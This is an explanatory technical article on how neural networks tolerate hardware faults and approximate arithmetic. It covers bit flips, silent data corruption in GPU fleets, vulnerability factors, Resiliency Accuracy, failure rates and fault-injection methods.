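# How well neural networks tolerate hardware faults and approximate arithmetic, and whether one score can predict it

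## Neural network arithmetic, hardware faults and approximate circuits

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets many of the numbers used in the multiplications by adjusting them on labelled examples until most outputs are right. Running the trained network on new inputs is called inference.

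A network's tolerance is how little its accuracy falls when some of this arithmetic is wrong. A fault occurs when hardware breaks or is disturbed, making it hold or compute a wrong value. Designers also deliberately build circuits that return slightly wrong results, because these circuits are smaller and use less energy. In *Approximate Fault-Tolerant Neural Network Systems*, Traiola, Pappalardo and colleagues (2024) describe errors from faults as unintentional and errors from such circuits as intentional, and argue that engineers should study them together.

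### A layer as multiplication and addition

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. For three inputs:

y = Φ(x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + b)

The inputs x and the outputs y are activations, and Φ is the activation function. The most common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged.

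A neuron with inputs 20, 15 and 7, weights 25, −18 and 11, and bias −40 multiplies each input by its weight to get 500, −270 and 77. These products and the bias add up to 267, which ReLU leaves unchanged.

These are whole numbers because of quantization, which replaces the trained network's fractional numbers with small integers and a shared scale factor. A signed 8-bit integer ranges from −128 to 127. With a scale of 0.01, the integer 25 represents a weight of 0.25. *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues, 2022) reports that an 8-bit fixed-point multiplication uses 18.5 times less energy than a 32-bit floating-point one, and that 8-bit inference can nearly match the accuracy of the 32-bit version. A floating-point number stores a fraction and an exponent separately, which gives it a far wider range. The total of 267 no longer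 fits in 8 bits, so the hardware rescales it before the next layer. If it divides by 64 and rounds, the neuron's output is 4.

A layer is many such neurons side by side. In a fully connected layer, each neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input. A convolutional layer slides one small grid of weights, called a kernel or filter, across the whole image, so it uses the same weights at every position. Pooling layers shrink the result by keeping only the largest or average value in each small neighbourhood. Batch normalization keeps values in a steady range by subtracting a mean, dividing by a standard deviation, then multiplying by one trained number and adding another. A residual connection adds the input of a group of layers to the group's output, so those layers only need to compute a correction.

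Nearly all the computation is still multiplication and addition. Engineers count multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total as one multiply-accumulate operation. Armeniakos and colleagues report that recent convolutional networks need tens of billions of these operations. Google's first TPU, a chip for neural networks, has about 64,000 units that perform only this operation.

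### Four families of networks

Most experiments on tolerance use image classifiers from a few well-known families.

- **LeNet.** LeNet-5, which Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1998 for reading handwritten digits, has only about 60,000 weights. In its usual modern form it has two convolutional layers, each followed by pooling, and then three fully connected layers.
- **VGG.** VGG, from the University of Oxford in 2014, is a plain chain of layers with small 3×3 filters; VGG-16 has 13 convolutional and three fully connected ones. It has about 138 million weights, most of them in the fully connected layers.
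- **ResNet.** Microsoft researchers introduced ResNet in 2015, with residual connections and batch normalization that made much deeper networks trainable. ResNet-50 has 50 layers with weights and about 26 million weights in all, and the common versions run from 18 layers to 152.
- **EfficientNet.** Google researchers designed EfficientNet in 2019 as a family that grows in depth, width and image resolution together, from about 5 million weights in version B0 to 66 million in B7. B0 has 16 blocks, which filter each channel of the image separately, reweight the channels, and use a smooth activation function in place of ReLU.

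The sizes given for VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet are for the versions built for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. Researchers often shrink these networks for smaller images, so networks with the same name can have different numbers of weights.

### Where faults come from and where they strike

Radiation is the classic cause of transient faults, which corrupt a value once without damaging the circuit. A high-energy particle, often from cosmic rays, leaves enough charge in a circuit to turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. A weight corrupted in memory this way stays wrong for every later inference until something writes the correct value back.

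A permanent fault persists in the circuit, as when a manufacturing defect leaves a wire stuck at 0 or 1. Ageing also causes lasting damage, but more slowly. A transistor switches on when its input passes a threshold voltage, and years of electrical stress raise that threshold. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise of about 50 millivolts after ten years. The higher threshold makes the transistor switch more slowly. If the slowest path through a circuit takes longer than one clock cycle, the register at the end of that path captures the signal before it has settled.

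Ageing slows circuits more when the supply voltage is low. In the simplified formula that Sarmadi and colleagues use, delay is inversely proportional to the supply voltage minus the threshold. With an illustrative threshold of 0.3 volts, a 50-millivolt rise in the threshold lengthens the delay by 11% at a supply of 0.8 volts and by 20% at 0.6 volts. In their simulation of a complete network in hardware, a modest level of ageing at 0.6 volts caused a 50% drop in classification accuracy. Designers normally prevent timing errors by running the clock slower than a new chip would allow, which makes the chip slower from the first day. Some instead lower the voltage to save power and accept occasional timing errors.

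Where a fault occurs matters as much as what causes it. Memory holds the weights, and one corrupted weight in a convolutional layer enters the sum at every position in the image. Large chips usually protect memory with error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a flipped bit. A register, the small store next to an arithmetic unit, holds a value only briefly, so a flipped bit there tends to affect fewer results. A defective multiplier can corrupt any product it computes, and error-correcting codes in memory do not help because the product is already wrong when it is stored.

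In practice, permanent faults can be hard to distinguish from transient ones because they may not affect every run. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, traced each corruption they detected in a production fleet to a permanent fault in a specific graphics processor (GPU), but none of these faults showed up on every run. On one faulty GPU, they trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run went visibly wrong.

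### One flipped bit, followed to the output

The first weight of the neuron above, 25, is stored in memory as 00011001. The table shows the effect on the neuron of flipping one bit of this weight while everything else stays correct.

| Bit flipped | Stored bits | Weight | Total | Output after ReLU and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 00011001 | 25 | 267 | 4 |
| lowest | 00011000 | 24 | 247 | 4 |
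| second highest | 01011001 | 89 | 1,547 | 24 |
| highest (the sign) | 10011001 | −103 | −2,293 | 0 |

The error in the lowest bit changes the total by 20, but rounding removes the difference. This is called masking, because the error disappears before it reaches the network's output. Whether it happens here depends on the correct total. If that had been 240, the error would have changed it to 220 and the output would have dropped from 4 to 3. Errors in the two high bits are not masked. One makes the output six times too large, and the other sets the neuron's output to zero.

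Even a flipped sign bit can be harmless on another input. If the first activation is 2 instead of 20, the correct total is −183 and the corrupted one is −439, and ReLU turns both into zero. Later layers can also remove errors. If a neighbouring neuron in the same pooling window has an output of 30, a layer that keeps the maximum discards this neuron's output whether it is the correct 4 or the corrupted 24. A classifier reports only its highest-scoring class, so errors that don't change which class scores highest don't change the reported result. Measurements are needed to determine how far the bit's position and the number format decide the loss of accuracy.

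Treating a hardware fault as a single flipped bit is a simplification. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a simulation of faults in the logic gates of a modern GPU that took more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip patterns. Other corrupted results became zero, infinity or "not a number", the code that floating-point hardware uses for an undefined result.

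### Silent data corruption in working fleets

An error that escapes masking may crash or hang the system, which at least makes the failure noticeable. Silent data corruption is worse, because the system delivers a wrong result without any crash or warning.

The best recent study of silent data corruption is ByteDance's *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 23 defective GPUs from clusters that train large language models. Their temperatures, clock frequencies and error counts from the memory's error-correcting codes looked the same as those of healthy GPUs. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many defects show only with particular operations and input values. Testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases. Another 40% appeared around a year after deployment, which the researchers interpret as a sign of ageing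 rather than poor manufacturing.

They tested matrix multiplication in several number formats on four of the GPUs. Standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic failed on three, 8-bit integer arithmetic on two, and the 16-bit formats on none. They attribute this to high-precision circuits being larger and so having more places for a defect. That is plausible, but it would not by itself explain the 8-bit failures, and four GPUs is a very small sample.

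Masking also appears in their data. One GPU returned values that were off by less than a thousandth, so later additions or activation functions could absorb the errors. In a separate test, the researchers altered 10% of the values in a training run, by 1% or by 10% each, and the training loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) at first changed by less than 5%. This robustness benefits a network's users but makes it harder for engineers to find defective chips.

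Meta (2025) puts the rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical figure of one per million for bit flips from radiation. The blog *Computer Architecture Today* points out that "one in a thousand" counts chips with a defect, not how often each of them produces a wrong result. Lei and colleagues come closer to a rate of incidents. They detected 18 in 35 million GPU-hours, or roughly one every eight days for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, which excludes any their detector missed. All of these fleet studies focus more on training, where one bad value can spread through a whole cluster, while most laboratory work on tolerance concerns inference.

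### Multipliers that are wrong by design

A binary multiplier circuit works like long multiplication. It multiplies one number by each bit of the other, shifts the results into place, and adds them up. An approximate multiplier leaves out some of the logic, so it returns slightly wrong products for some inputs.

In *Trading Accuracy for Power with an Underdesigned Multiplier Architecture* (2011), Kulkarni, Gupta and Ercegovac described a small approximate circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers, each between 0 and 3. Only one of the 16 possible input pairs, 3×3, needs a fourth output bit, because 9 is 1001 in binary. For that pair, the circuit returns 111, which is 7. The other 15 products are exact, and the circuit takes up about half the area of an exact version.

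Larger multipliers combine such blocks. To multiply 7 by 11, the circuit splits 7 into 4×1 + 3 and 11 into 4×2 + 3. The exact result is 16×(1×2) + 4×(1×3 + 3×2) + 3×3 = 77. The approximate block computes 3×3 as 7, so the product becomes 75. This is the third product in the example neuron. The other two contain no 3×3, so the total falls from 267 to 265 and the output is still 4.

At 8 bits this multiplier is wrong for 46% of input pairs, by 3.25% on average and 22% at worst, but it uses about 41% less power than an exact one. Designers accept these errors because a network repeats the operation so many times and often masks small errors. The saving is smaller across a whole chip. In the designs that Kulkarni and colleagues tried, total power fell by 18% in a signal filter full of multiplications and by only 1.5% in a small general-purpose processor. Neural network chips are more like the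 filter, but memory accounts for 30% to 80% of system energy in the studies that Armeniakos and colleagues cite, and a lower-power multiplier doesn't reduce that energy.

Newer circuits err far less often. Jaswal, Krishna and Srinivasu (2025), in *Low Power Approximate Multiplier Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, approximate the step that adds up the rows. Their building block adds four bits but has only two output bits, which can express at most 3, so four ones give 3 instead of 4. Each of the four added bits is one only when two input bits are both one, so for random inputs all four are one with a probability of (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. The full 8-bit multiplier is wrong for 7% of input pairs, has a mean relative error of 0.1%, and uses up to 30% less energy than the best earlier approximate designs they compared. In LeNet-5, tested on 500 images of handwritten digits, it gave 96.45%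 accuracy against 98.24% with exact multiplication, a difference of about nine images.

Both circuits err only on the low side, giving 7 instead of 9 and 3 instead of 4. When hundreds of products are added together, these errors accumulate, whereas errors of mixed sign would partly cancel. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Approximate Multiplier Designs for Energy Efficiency*, give this as one reason some multipliers that did well in a shallow digit classifier did badly in AlexNet, a deeper network. A multiplier's average error alone is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in a network, and designers now choose from large published libraries of circuits with very different error patterns.

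### Why tolerance is a reliability property

A neural network's accuracy on fault-free hardware does not determine its tolerance, which is how much of that accuracy remains when the arithmetic is wrong. Two networks could both classify 92% of test images correctly on a healthy chip and fall to 91% and 60% under the same faults. Reliability engineering studies whether a system keeps working when its parts malfunction, a question that can be answered only for a stated kind and amount of malfunction.

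Resistance to manipulated inputs is also different from tolerance of hardware faults. An attacker alters the image, perhaps by a few invisible changes to its pixels, and the network gives a wrong answer even though the hardware works correctly. A hardware fault causes errors in the computation on an ordinary image. Taheri (2026), in *PhD Thesis Summary*, makes this distinction and excludes both adversarial attacks and software reliability from its scope.

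An attacker can also cause faults by flipping chosen bits in memory, and Traiola and colleagues include malicious attacks among the events that deliberate fault experiments can imitate. These attacks are a borderline case because the faults are in the hardware but their locations aren't random. A network that loses little accuracy on average over random flips may still fail badly when an attacker picks the few most damaging ones.

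## Choosing the fault model and the measure of failure

Calling a network "tolerant" doesn't specify which faults it has to withstand or what counts as failure. Engineers have to decide both before they measure anything, and their choices can change how networks rank against each other.

The first choice is the fault model, which defines what values the faults corrupt, how, and how often. Many studies of transient faults flip one random bit per inference. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance* that this is reasonable for spacecraft because an inference takes milliseconds, so two independent particle strikes in that time are very unlikely. They also assume that error-correcting codes protect the main memory, so only the arithmetic units and their registers are exposed. *TreeFI* (2026) also assumes a single fault,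 and leaves out multi-bit errors because modelling them accurately would require detailed study of the hardware.

The other common fault model assumes that every stored bit flips independently with the same small probability, called the bit error rate. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) calls this a first approximation that suits isolated memory errors. The model leaves out cells stuck at one value, bursts of neighbouring errors and the failure of a whole row of memory.

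### Accuracy at a given error rate

When the fault model is a bit error rate, the simplest measure of failure is the accuracy that remains at a given rate. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) flipped bits in the weights and activations of a 16-bit floating-point ResNet-50, with 100 runs at each rate. Accuracy barely changed up to a rate of 10⁻⁹, or one bit in a billion. At 10⁻⁸, most runs stayed reasonably accurate, but some collapsed towards zero. At 10⁻⁷, accuracy was near zero in most runs.

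The number of flips explains the split at 10⁻⁸. The weights of ResNet-50 take up roughly 400 million bits, so each run had about four flipped weight bits, plus some in the activations. The result depended on whether any of these flips hit a damaging bit, so few individual runs would have an accuracy close to the average at that rate.

Engineers can also measure the highest error rate that keeps accuracy within a set margin. *SANAI* (2026), which describes a way to embed error-correcting codes in the weights, calls this the critical bit error rate and puts it at 2×10⁻⁷ for an unprotected ResNet-50. Yet most of the runs by Ko and colleagues failed at half that rate. Both results can be right, because the critical rate depends on the margin, the number format and which values have their bits flipped.

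Designers choose the margin of accuracy loss they will accept. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (2026) allows a language model to lose up to 0.5% of its accuracy and adjusts the supply voltage of an ageing chip accordingly. Changing the margin can also change which of two networks looks better, because their accuracy curves may cross.

### Counting changed predictions

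The silent data corruption rate is the share of faults that silently make the output wrong. For most programs, "wrong" means that any bit of the output differs. That is too strict for a classifier, whose output is a ranked list of classes with a confidence score for each. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, therefore defined four kinds of corruption:

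- **SDC-1:** the top class differs from the fault-free one.
- **SDC-5:** the new top class was not even among the fault-free top five.
- **SDC-10% and SDC-20%:** the confidence score of the top class moves by more than 10% or 20%.

For networks with 1,000 classes, the four rates were almost equal, because a fault that changed the top class usually replaced it with an unrelated one. The rates differed for a small network with ten classes. SDC-5 was rare because the top five include half of all classes, while large changes in confidence were common.

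SDC-1 is also the share of predictions that change when each inference receives one fault. This share can exceed the accuracy loss, because some changes correct a wrong prediction or replace one wrong class with another. Suppose faults change 100 of 10,000 predictions: 50 from right to wrong, 20 from wrong to right, and 30 from one wrong class to another. The share of changed predictions is 1%, but accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. Vinck and colleagues call changes from right to wrong destructive and changes from wrong to right constructive. In their tests on satellite images, fewer than 0.3% of faults were destructive.

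Published rates are hard to compare even when they use the same definition. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), collects estimates of how often a single transient error reaches the output. The estimate is 1.04% for VGG-16 and 0.15% for VGG-19. But the two figures come from different teams' fault injectors, and the first is for 32-bit fixed-point numbers while the second is for 8-bit integers, so the sevenfold gap is weak evidence of a difference between the networks themselves.

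### Vulnerability factors

A vulnerability factor is the probability that a fault in a given place changes the output. Mukherjee, Weaver and colleagues (2003) introduced the idea in processor design, in *A Systematic Methodology to Compute the Architectural Vulnerability Factors*. Each bit in each clock cycle scores 1 if flipping it would make the program's result wrong and 0 if not. The average over all bits and cycles is the architectural vulnerability factor. If it is 10% for some part of a chip, one in ten bit flips there leads to a wrong result.

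In *PVF*, Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024) define Meta's version, the Parameter Vulnerability Factor, as the probability that corrupting a given weight, or group of weights, makes a network's output incorrect. They flip a random bit in the chosen group, run the network on test data, and repeat this N times with new faults and inputs. If D correct predictions become incorrect, the factor is D/N. Meta used these factors to decide how to handle errors in its own AI chip.

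Their main test was a recommendation model that predicts whether a user will click on something. A single bit flip in its final group of layers spoiled 0.4% of predictions. For most of its embedding tables, which translate categories into lists of numbers, the figure was below 0.0001%. The model reads only a few entries in these tables for each prediction, so most flips land in entries it doesn't use.

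The factor is calculated as if a flip has already happened in the chosen group, so it overstates the risk from small groups. In LeNet, the first convolutional layer had the highest factor, but it has only 150 weights, compared with 30,720 in the first fully connected layer. Random flips in memory would hit the larger layer about 200 times as often. Even if the larger layer's factor were ten times lower, that layer would cause about 20 times as many wrong predictions. Jiao and colleagues give the same warning and suggest that an equal bit error rate would be fairer than an equal number of flips.

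*ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses PVF with a different meaning, Program Vulnerability Factor, which is estimated by flipping bits only in software variables. The paper compares this estimate with the architectural vulnerability factor from a detailed simulation of a systolic array, a grid of multiply-accumulate units that pass values to their neighbours. Across ten networks, the software estimate was on average 5.3 times too high because it doesn't account for errors that the hardware masks.

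The overestimate also varied between networks. DeiT-T, a small vision transformer (a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another), fell from 9.95% under software injection to 0.91% under hardware simulation. MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, fell from 2.67% to 1.00%. The most vulnerable of the ten networks is therefore DeiT-T under software injection but MobileNetV2 under hardware simulation. The two orderings are still roughly similar, and their rank correlation works out at about 0.83, on a scale from −1 for reversed orderings to 1 for identical ones.

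An architecture's vulnerability factor can also vary with its training data. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025), the probability of a critical fault in LeNet was more than ten times higher after training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, than after training on handwritten digits. *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (2023) uses "vulnerability factor" differently, to mean the accuracy that a network regains when only one layer is kept free of faults.

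### Resiliency Accuracy

Resiliency Accuracy is the accuracy of a network given that one transient error has occurred. *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) proposed it because failure counts measure how often a device fails but not how well the network works afterwards. In principle, computing it means flipping the bit in each of the chip's flip-flops (the circuits that each store one bit of a register) in turn and averaging the network's accuracy. Simulating the circuit in that detail is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than running the network in software, so common tools such as PyTorchFI flip bits in weights and activations, chosen at random with equal probability, and average the results.

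*Thales* objects to this shortcut for two reasons. First, a flipped weight in software corrupts every output that depends on it, but a flip-flop may hold a weight for only four uses before a new one replaces it, so only four outputs go wrong. Second, values are not equally likely to be hit, because those that stay in the hardware longer or occupy more of it are more exposed.

To work out the true probabilities, picture a grid with one row for each flip-flop and one column for each clock cycle. A transient fault lands on one cell at random. The probability that it corrupts a particular weight is the share of cells which that weight occupies:

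p = (layer's share of running time) × (share of flip-flops that hold weights) × (1 / number of weights in the layer)

The layer's share of all multiply-accumulate operations approximates its share of running time. In the systolic array that the team simulated, 31% of flip-flops hold weights. In a layer with 1,000 weights that does 90% of the operations, each weight therefore has a probability of 0.9 × 0.31 / 1,000, or about 2.8×10⁻⁴. In a layer with 100,000 weights that does 10% of the operations, the probability is about 3.1×10⁻⁷, or 900 times lower. In YOLOv3, an object-detection network, the calculated probabilities for weights in two convolutional layers differed by a factor of 60.

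Resiliency Accuracy then weights the accuracy A(j) under each possible fault j by the probability p(j) of that fault:

RA = Σ p(j) × A(j)

There are far too many possible faults to test them all, so the method samples the more likely and more damaging ones more often and corrects for this when averaging the results.

The probabilities matched detailed circuit simulation with a correlation of 0.9998, although this compared whole categories of flip-flop, not individual weights. The team compared accuracy on two networks and 20 images. Simulation gave 93.1% for CifarNet and 88.4% for ResNet-18, and the estimates were 92.4% and 87.0%. To get this close, the team needed to know how much of the hardware was in use (26% and 37%), because assuming full use made the estimates 4% to 6% too low.

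The usual estimate, which assumes equal probabilities, is that AlexNet loses only 0.7% of accuracy after a fault, while *Thales* puts the loss at 11.4%. Most of this gap comes from control flip-flops rather than unequal probabilities. Control flip-flops direct the flow of data and have no counterpart among the network's variables. A fault in a chip-wide control flip-flop usually crashes the accelerator, which counts as zero accuracy. These make up 11.3% of the flip-flops in NVDLA, the Nvidia accelerator design that the team used. When Tyagi and colleagues assumed that they never fail, Resiliency Accuracy rose by more than 10% and ended slightly above the usual estimate. The unequal probabilities matter once control faults are included, because giving every fault the same weight then makes the network look too fragile.

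A crash wipes out any network's accuracy, so this part of the loss probably reflects the chip more than the network and does little to rank networks on the same chip. Some evidence suggests that the corrected estimate changes the ranking anyway. The team ran an automated search for tolerant network designs with each estimate, and the best four designs from the search that used the corrected estimate had 9% higher Resiliency Accuracy on average. But the team also judged the designs by the corrected estimate, which favours that search.

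### Two networks that swap places

Two hypothetical networks each have 90% accuracy on fault-free hardware. In network A, 1% of faults cut accuracy to 10%, while in network B, 20% of faults cut it to 88%. The remaining faults have no effect in either network. Network B also uses four times as much memory, so it receives four times as many faults.

| Measure | Network A | Network B | More tolerant |
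|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that reduce accuracy at all | 1% | 20% | A |
| Faults that cost at least 20 points | 1% | 0% | B |
| Average accuracy after one fault | 89.2% | 89.6% | B |
| Average loss in the time A receives one fault | 0.8 points | 1.6 points | A |

Each of these measures can be right, depending on the application. Someone building a braking system would worry most about the faults that ruin nearly every prediction, and would choose B. For a service that sorts holiday photos, the average loss over time is probably enough, which favours A.

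Real networks show the same dependence on the definition of failure. For ten networks from their search, Tyagi and colleagues compared Resiliency Accuracy with a failure rate that counted only faults that reduced accuracy by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 20%, the correlation was −0.90, so networks with high accuracy after a fault also tended to have few failures. With a threshold of 40%, the correlation weakened to −0.53.

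### From one fault to failures per billion hours

Safety standards set limits on how often a device may fail, so they need a measure that includes time. The usual unit is failures in time, or FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. It normally includes crashes as well as silent corruption. For silent corruption alone, Li and colleagues calculate the rate for each component and add up the results:

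failure rate = raw fault rate × size × vulnerability factor

They estimate the raw rate at 20.49 FIT per megabit. At that rate, an 8-megabit buffer would have about 164 bit flips per billion hours. If 1% of those flips change the prediction, the buffer contributes 1.6 FIT.

This assumes that each flip affects only one inference. A flipped weight can stay in a buffer for many inferences, so *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) multiplies the rate by the expected number of inferences before the buffer reloads. With 50 inferences, the rate rises from 1.6 to 82 FIT.

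For the most safety-critical functions in cars, the limit is 10 FIT for the whole chip. At that rate, a million cars driven for an hour a day would have about four failures a year. A neural network accelerator gets a share of this limit in proportion to its area. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, 2024) assigns 12% of the chip's area to the smallest version of Arm's accelerator, which limits it to 1.2 FIT. (The paper prints 0.12, but its later figures fit 1.2.) At 0.3 milliseconds per inference, that allows one failure in 10¹⁶ inferences. All four versions exceeded their limits, even with crashes excluded.

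A network that is more vulnerable to each fault can still fail no more often if it spends less time computing and so is exposed to fewer faults. Vinck and colleagues pruned networks, removing the least important channels and retraining what was left, and then calculated failure rates for a hypothetical accelerator that performs a billion multiply-accumulate operations per second, runs ten inferences per second, and has one flip per hour when fully busy. A network with 50 million operations keeps it busy half the time and so receives 0.5 flips per hour. After pruning to 10 million operations, the network receives only 0.1 and could be five times as vulnerable to each flip without failing more often. Pruning ResNet-18 cut its operations to less than a fifth and made each fault more likely to change the prediction, but the failure rate stayed about the same.

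In the same calculation, MobileNetV2 had a failure rate two to three times lower than ResNet-18, which the team credits to its many channels. But in the hardware simulation by Tonetto and colleagues, a fault was more likely to change the prediction of MobileNetV2 (1.00%) than of ResNet-18 (0.64%). The images and the simulated circuits differed, so this is a loose comparison. MobileNetV2 also does less arithmetic per inference, so some of its lower hourly failure rate may come from faults having less time to occur.

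## Measuring accuracy loss by fault injection

Every measure of tolerance depends on knowing what individual faults do to a network. Engineers find this out by fault injection: they deliberately corrupt values in a running or simulated network and compare its output with the fault-free output. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the fault model, such as one flipped bit in one weight.
2. Choose where to inject the fault: in the network's values, in the processor's instructions, in a simulated circuit or in a real chip.
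3. Draw a random sample from all the faults that the model allows.
4. Run the test images once without any fault, then again with each fault in place.
5. Report the average accuracy loss, or the share of critical faults (those that change the top class), together with its uncertainty.

Sampling is necessary because even a small network has a huge number of possible faults. ResNet-20, which classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10, has 268,346 weights of 32 bits each. Each bit can be stuck at 0 or at 1, which makes about 17 million possible permanent faults. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, injected every one of them and ran all 10,000 test images each time, which took 37 days. Doing the same for MobileNetV2, which has 141 million possible faults, took another 54 days. Few teams can run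 experiments this large, but others can use the results to check sampling methods.

### Injecting into the network's values

The simplest approach is to change weights or activations in the software that runs the network. Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) did this in *Ares*, for what they describe as the first large-scale study of neural network fault tolerance. General-purpose injection tools of the time could slow a program by a factor of up to 488. Ares corrupts weights before the network runs, which adds no running time, and corrupts activations during the run, which slows it by a factor of at most 3.5. It flips randomly chosen bits at an error rate the user sets. The user repeats this with new random patterns and at other rates to get a curve of accuracy against error rate.

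Reagen and colleagues checked one such curve against a real chip. They lowered the supply voltage of the memory that held the weights until some of its cells failed, counted the bit errors, and measured how often the chip misclassified handwritten digits. Simulation at the same error rates agreed with the chip to within 12% on average. The network had only three fully connected layers, and errors affected only the weight memory. Memory errors are the easiest case for this kind of injection because each failed cell corresponds directly to a wrong bit in a weight. The 12% figure therefore doesn't show how well Ares would predict the effect of a defective multiplier or a fault in the control logic.

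### Injecting into instructions

An instruction-level injector alters the inputs or results of individual instructions while the program runs on a real processor, so it partly accounts for how the hardware uses each value. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with value-level injection for permanent GPU faults, using LeNet-5, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18. The instruction-level campaign injected every possible stuck bit in the registers and arithmetic units that one chosen thread (one of the many parallel strands of a GPU program) used. This took about 12,000 runs and 96 hours. The value-level campaign took three hours, but on a much larger computer.

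The share of critical faults differed between the two levels by a factor of up to three for MobileNetV2 and almost two for LeNet-5, but was about the same for ResNet-18. Value-level injection never caused a crash, while instruction-level faults in registers crashed up to 47.5% of MobileNetV2 runs, mostly by sending the program to an illegal memory address.

Some of this gap could arise because a stuck bit in a register corrupts many values, while a stuck bit in one weight corrupts only that weight. Esposito and colleagues therefore counted how often each hardware fault changed a bit, converted the count into a bit error rate, and injected random bit flips into the network's values at similar rates. The table shows the accuracy loss, calculated from their results for the unprotected networks at the higher of their two error-rate ranges (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵).

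| Where the errors were | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (value level) | 14.7 points | 57.5 points |
| Activations (value level) | 13.9 points | 14.2 points |
| Arithmetic units (instruction level) | 47.0 points | 20.9 points |

MobileNetV2 looks far more tolerant of weight errors than ResNet-18, far less tolerant of errors in the arithmetic units, and almost equally tolerant of activation errors. This is only one pair of networks, but no single ordering fits all three rows, which is a serious problem for any score meant to rank networks.

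### Injecting into a simulated circuit

A circuit-level simulation tracks the value in every register in every clock cycle. It is the most faithful kind of simulation in common use for this work, but it is extremely slow. Tonetto and colleagues report that simulating just the first layer of ResNet-50 on a complete chip with an 8×8 systolic array took an hour and 16 minutes. Their tool, ENFOR-SA, avoids most of this simulation time in two ways.

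ENFOR-SA simulates only the array instead of the whole chip, which cuts the time for that layer to about six seconds. Hardware of this kind splits a large matrix multiplication into small blocks called tiles. ENFOR-SA sends only the affected tile to the circuit model, flips a bit in one register during one clock cycle, and returns the result to PyTorch, the software that computes everything else. In a campaign of about 42 million faults on ten networks, this took on average only 6% longer than injecting faults into software variables.

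ENFOR-SA also flips the bit with less computation than HDFIT, an earlier tool. HDFIT adds an operation to every assignment in the circuit's code, which slows every simulated cycle. In a systolic array, each register copies its value from a neighbour, so ENFOR-SA only has to corrupt the value the register is about to copy. When Tonetto and colleagues injected the same faults with both tools, the corrupted outputs were identical, and ENFOR-SA was about twice as fast.

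Circuit-level injection also covers control faults. Each unit in the simulated array has a control bit that makes it accept the running total from the unit above. If that bit flips to 1 during a multiplication, the unit replaces its own total with its neighbour's, and the error travels down the column. Faults in the upper rows therefore do more damage, so designers can protect those units first.

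ENFOR-SA simulates the array but not the chip's buffers or main processor, so it can't give a failure rate for the whole chip. Within the array, value-level injection overstated the danger of faults because it missed hardware masking, whereas Esposito and colleagues found that it understated the danger on their GPU. Both results can be true because value-level injection also misses the way one fault can corrupt many values, and that omission makes a network look too robust. Masking probably mattered more for transient faults in the array, and the spread of errors for permanent faults in the GPU. If so, no fixed correction factor can turn value-level results into hardware results.

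### Checks against particle beams and real chips

The most realistic way to test transient faults is to put a working chip in a neutron beam. The beam is so much more intense than natural radiation that a few days in it can equal thousands of years of natural exposure. But engineers see only the final output and very little of what happened inside the chip, so *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* uses circuit simulation instead.

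Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, combined the two approaches. They exposed GPUs to the equivalent of more than 380,000 years of natural neutrons while the GPUs ran several networks, including YOLOv3. They then injected faults into YOLOv3 at instruction level with four fault models:

- one flipped bit in the result of an instruction;
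- a random value in place of the result;
- random values in all 32 threads of a warp, a group of threads that the GPU runs together;
- zeros in all 32 threads of a warp.

The warp models came from earlier circuit simulations, in which a single fault in a shared part such as the scheduler corrupted a whole warp. Running the circuit simulation itself was not feasible because even one matrix multiplication setup would have taken about 480,000 hours.

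Injecting only single bit flips greatly underestimated the share of critical errors. The four fault models combined produced a share 3.5 times higher than single flips in 16-bit arithmetic and 8.7 times higher in 32-bit arithmetic, very close to the share measured in the beam. This match is weaker evidence than it seems because, to save time, the team injected faults only on video frames that had already produced critical errors in the beam, which probably raised the simulated rate. They also injected each type of fault equally often, though neutrons may not cause the four types equally often. The comparison between single flips and the combined models is more reliable because both used the same frames.

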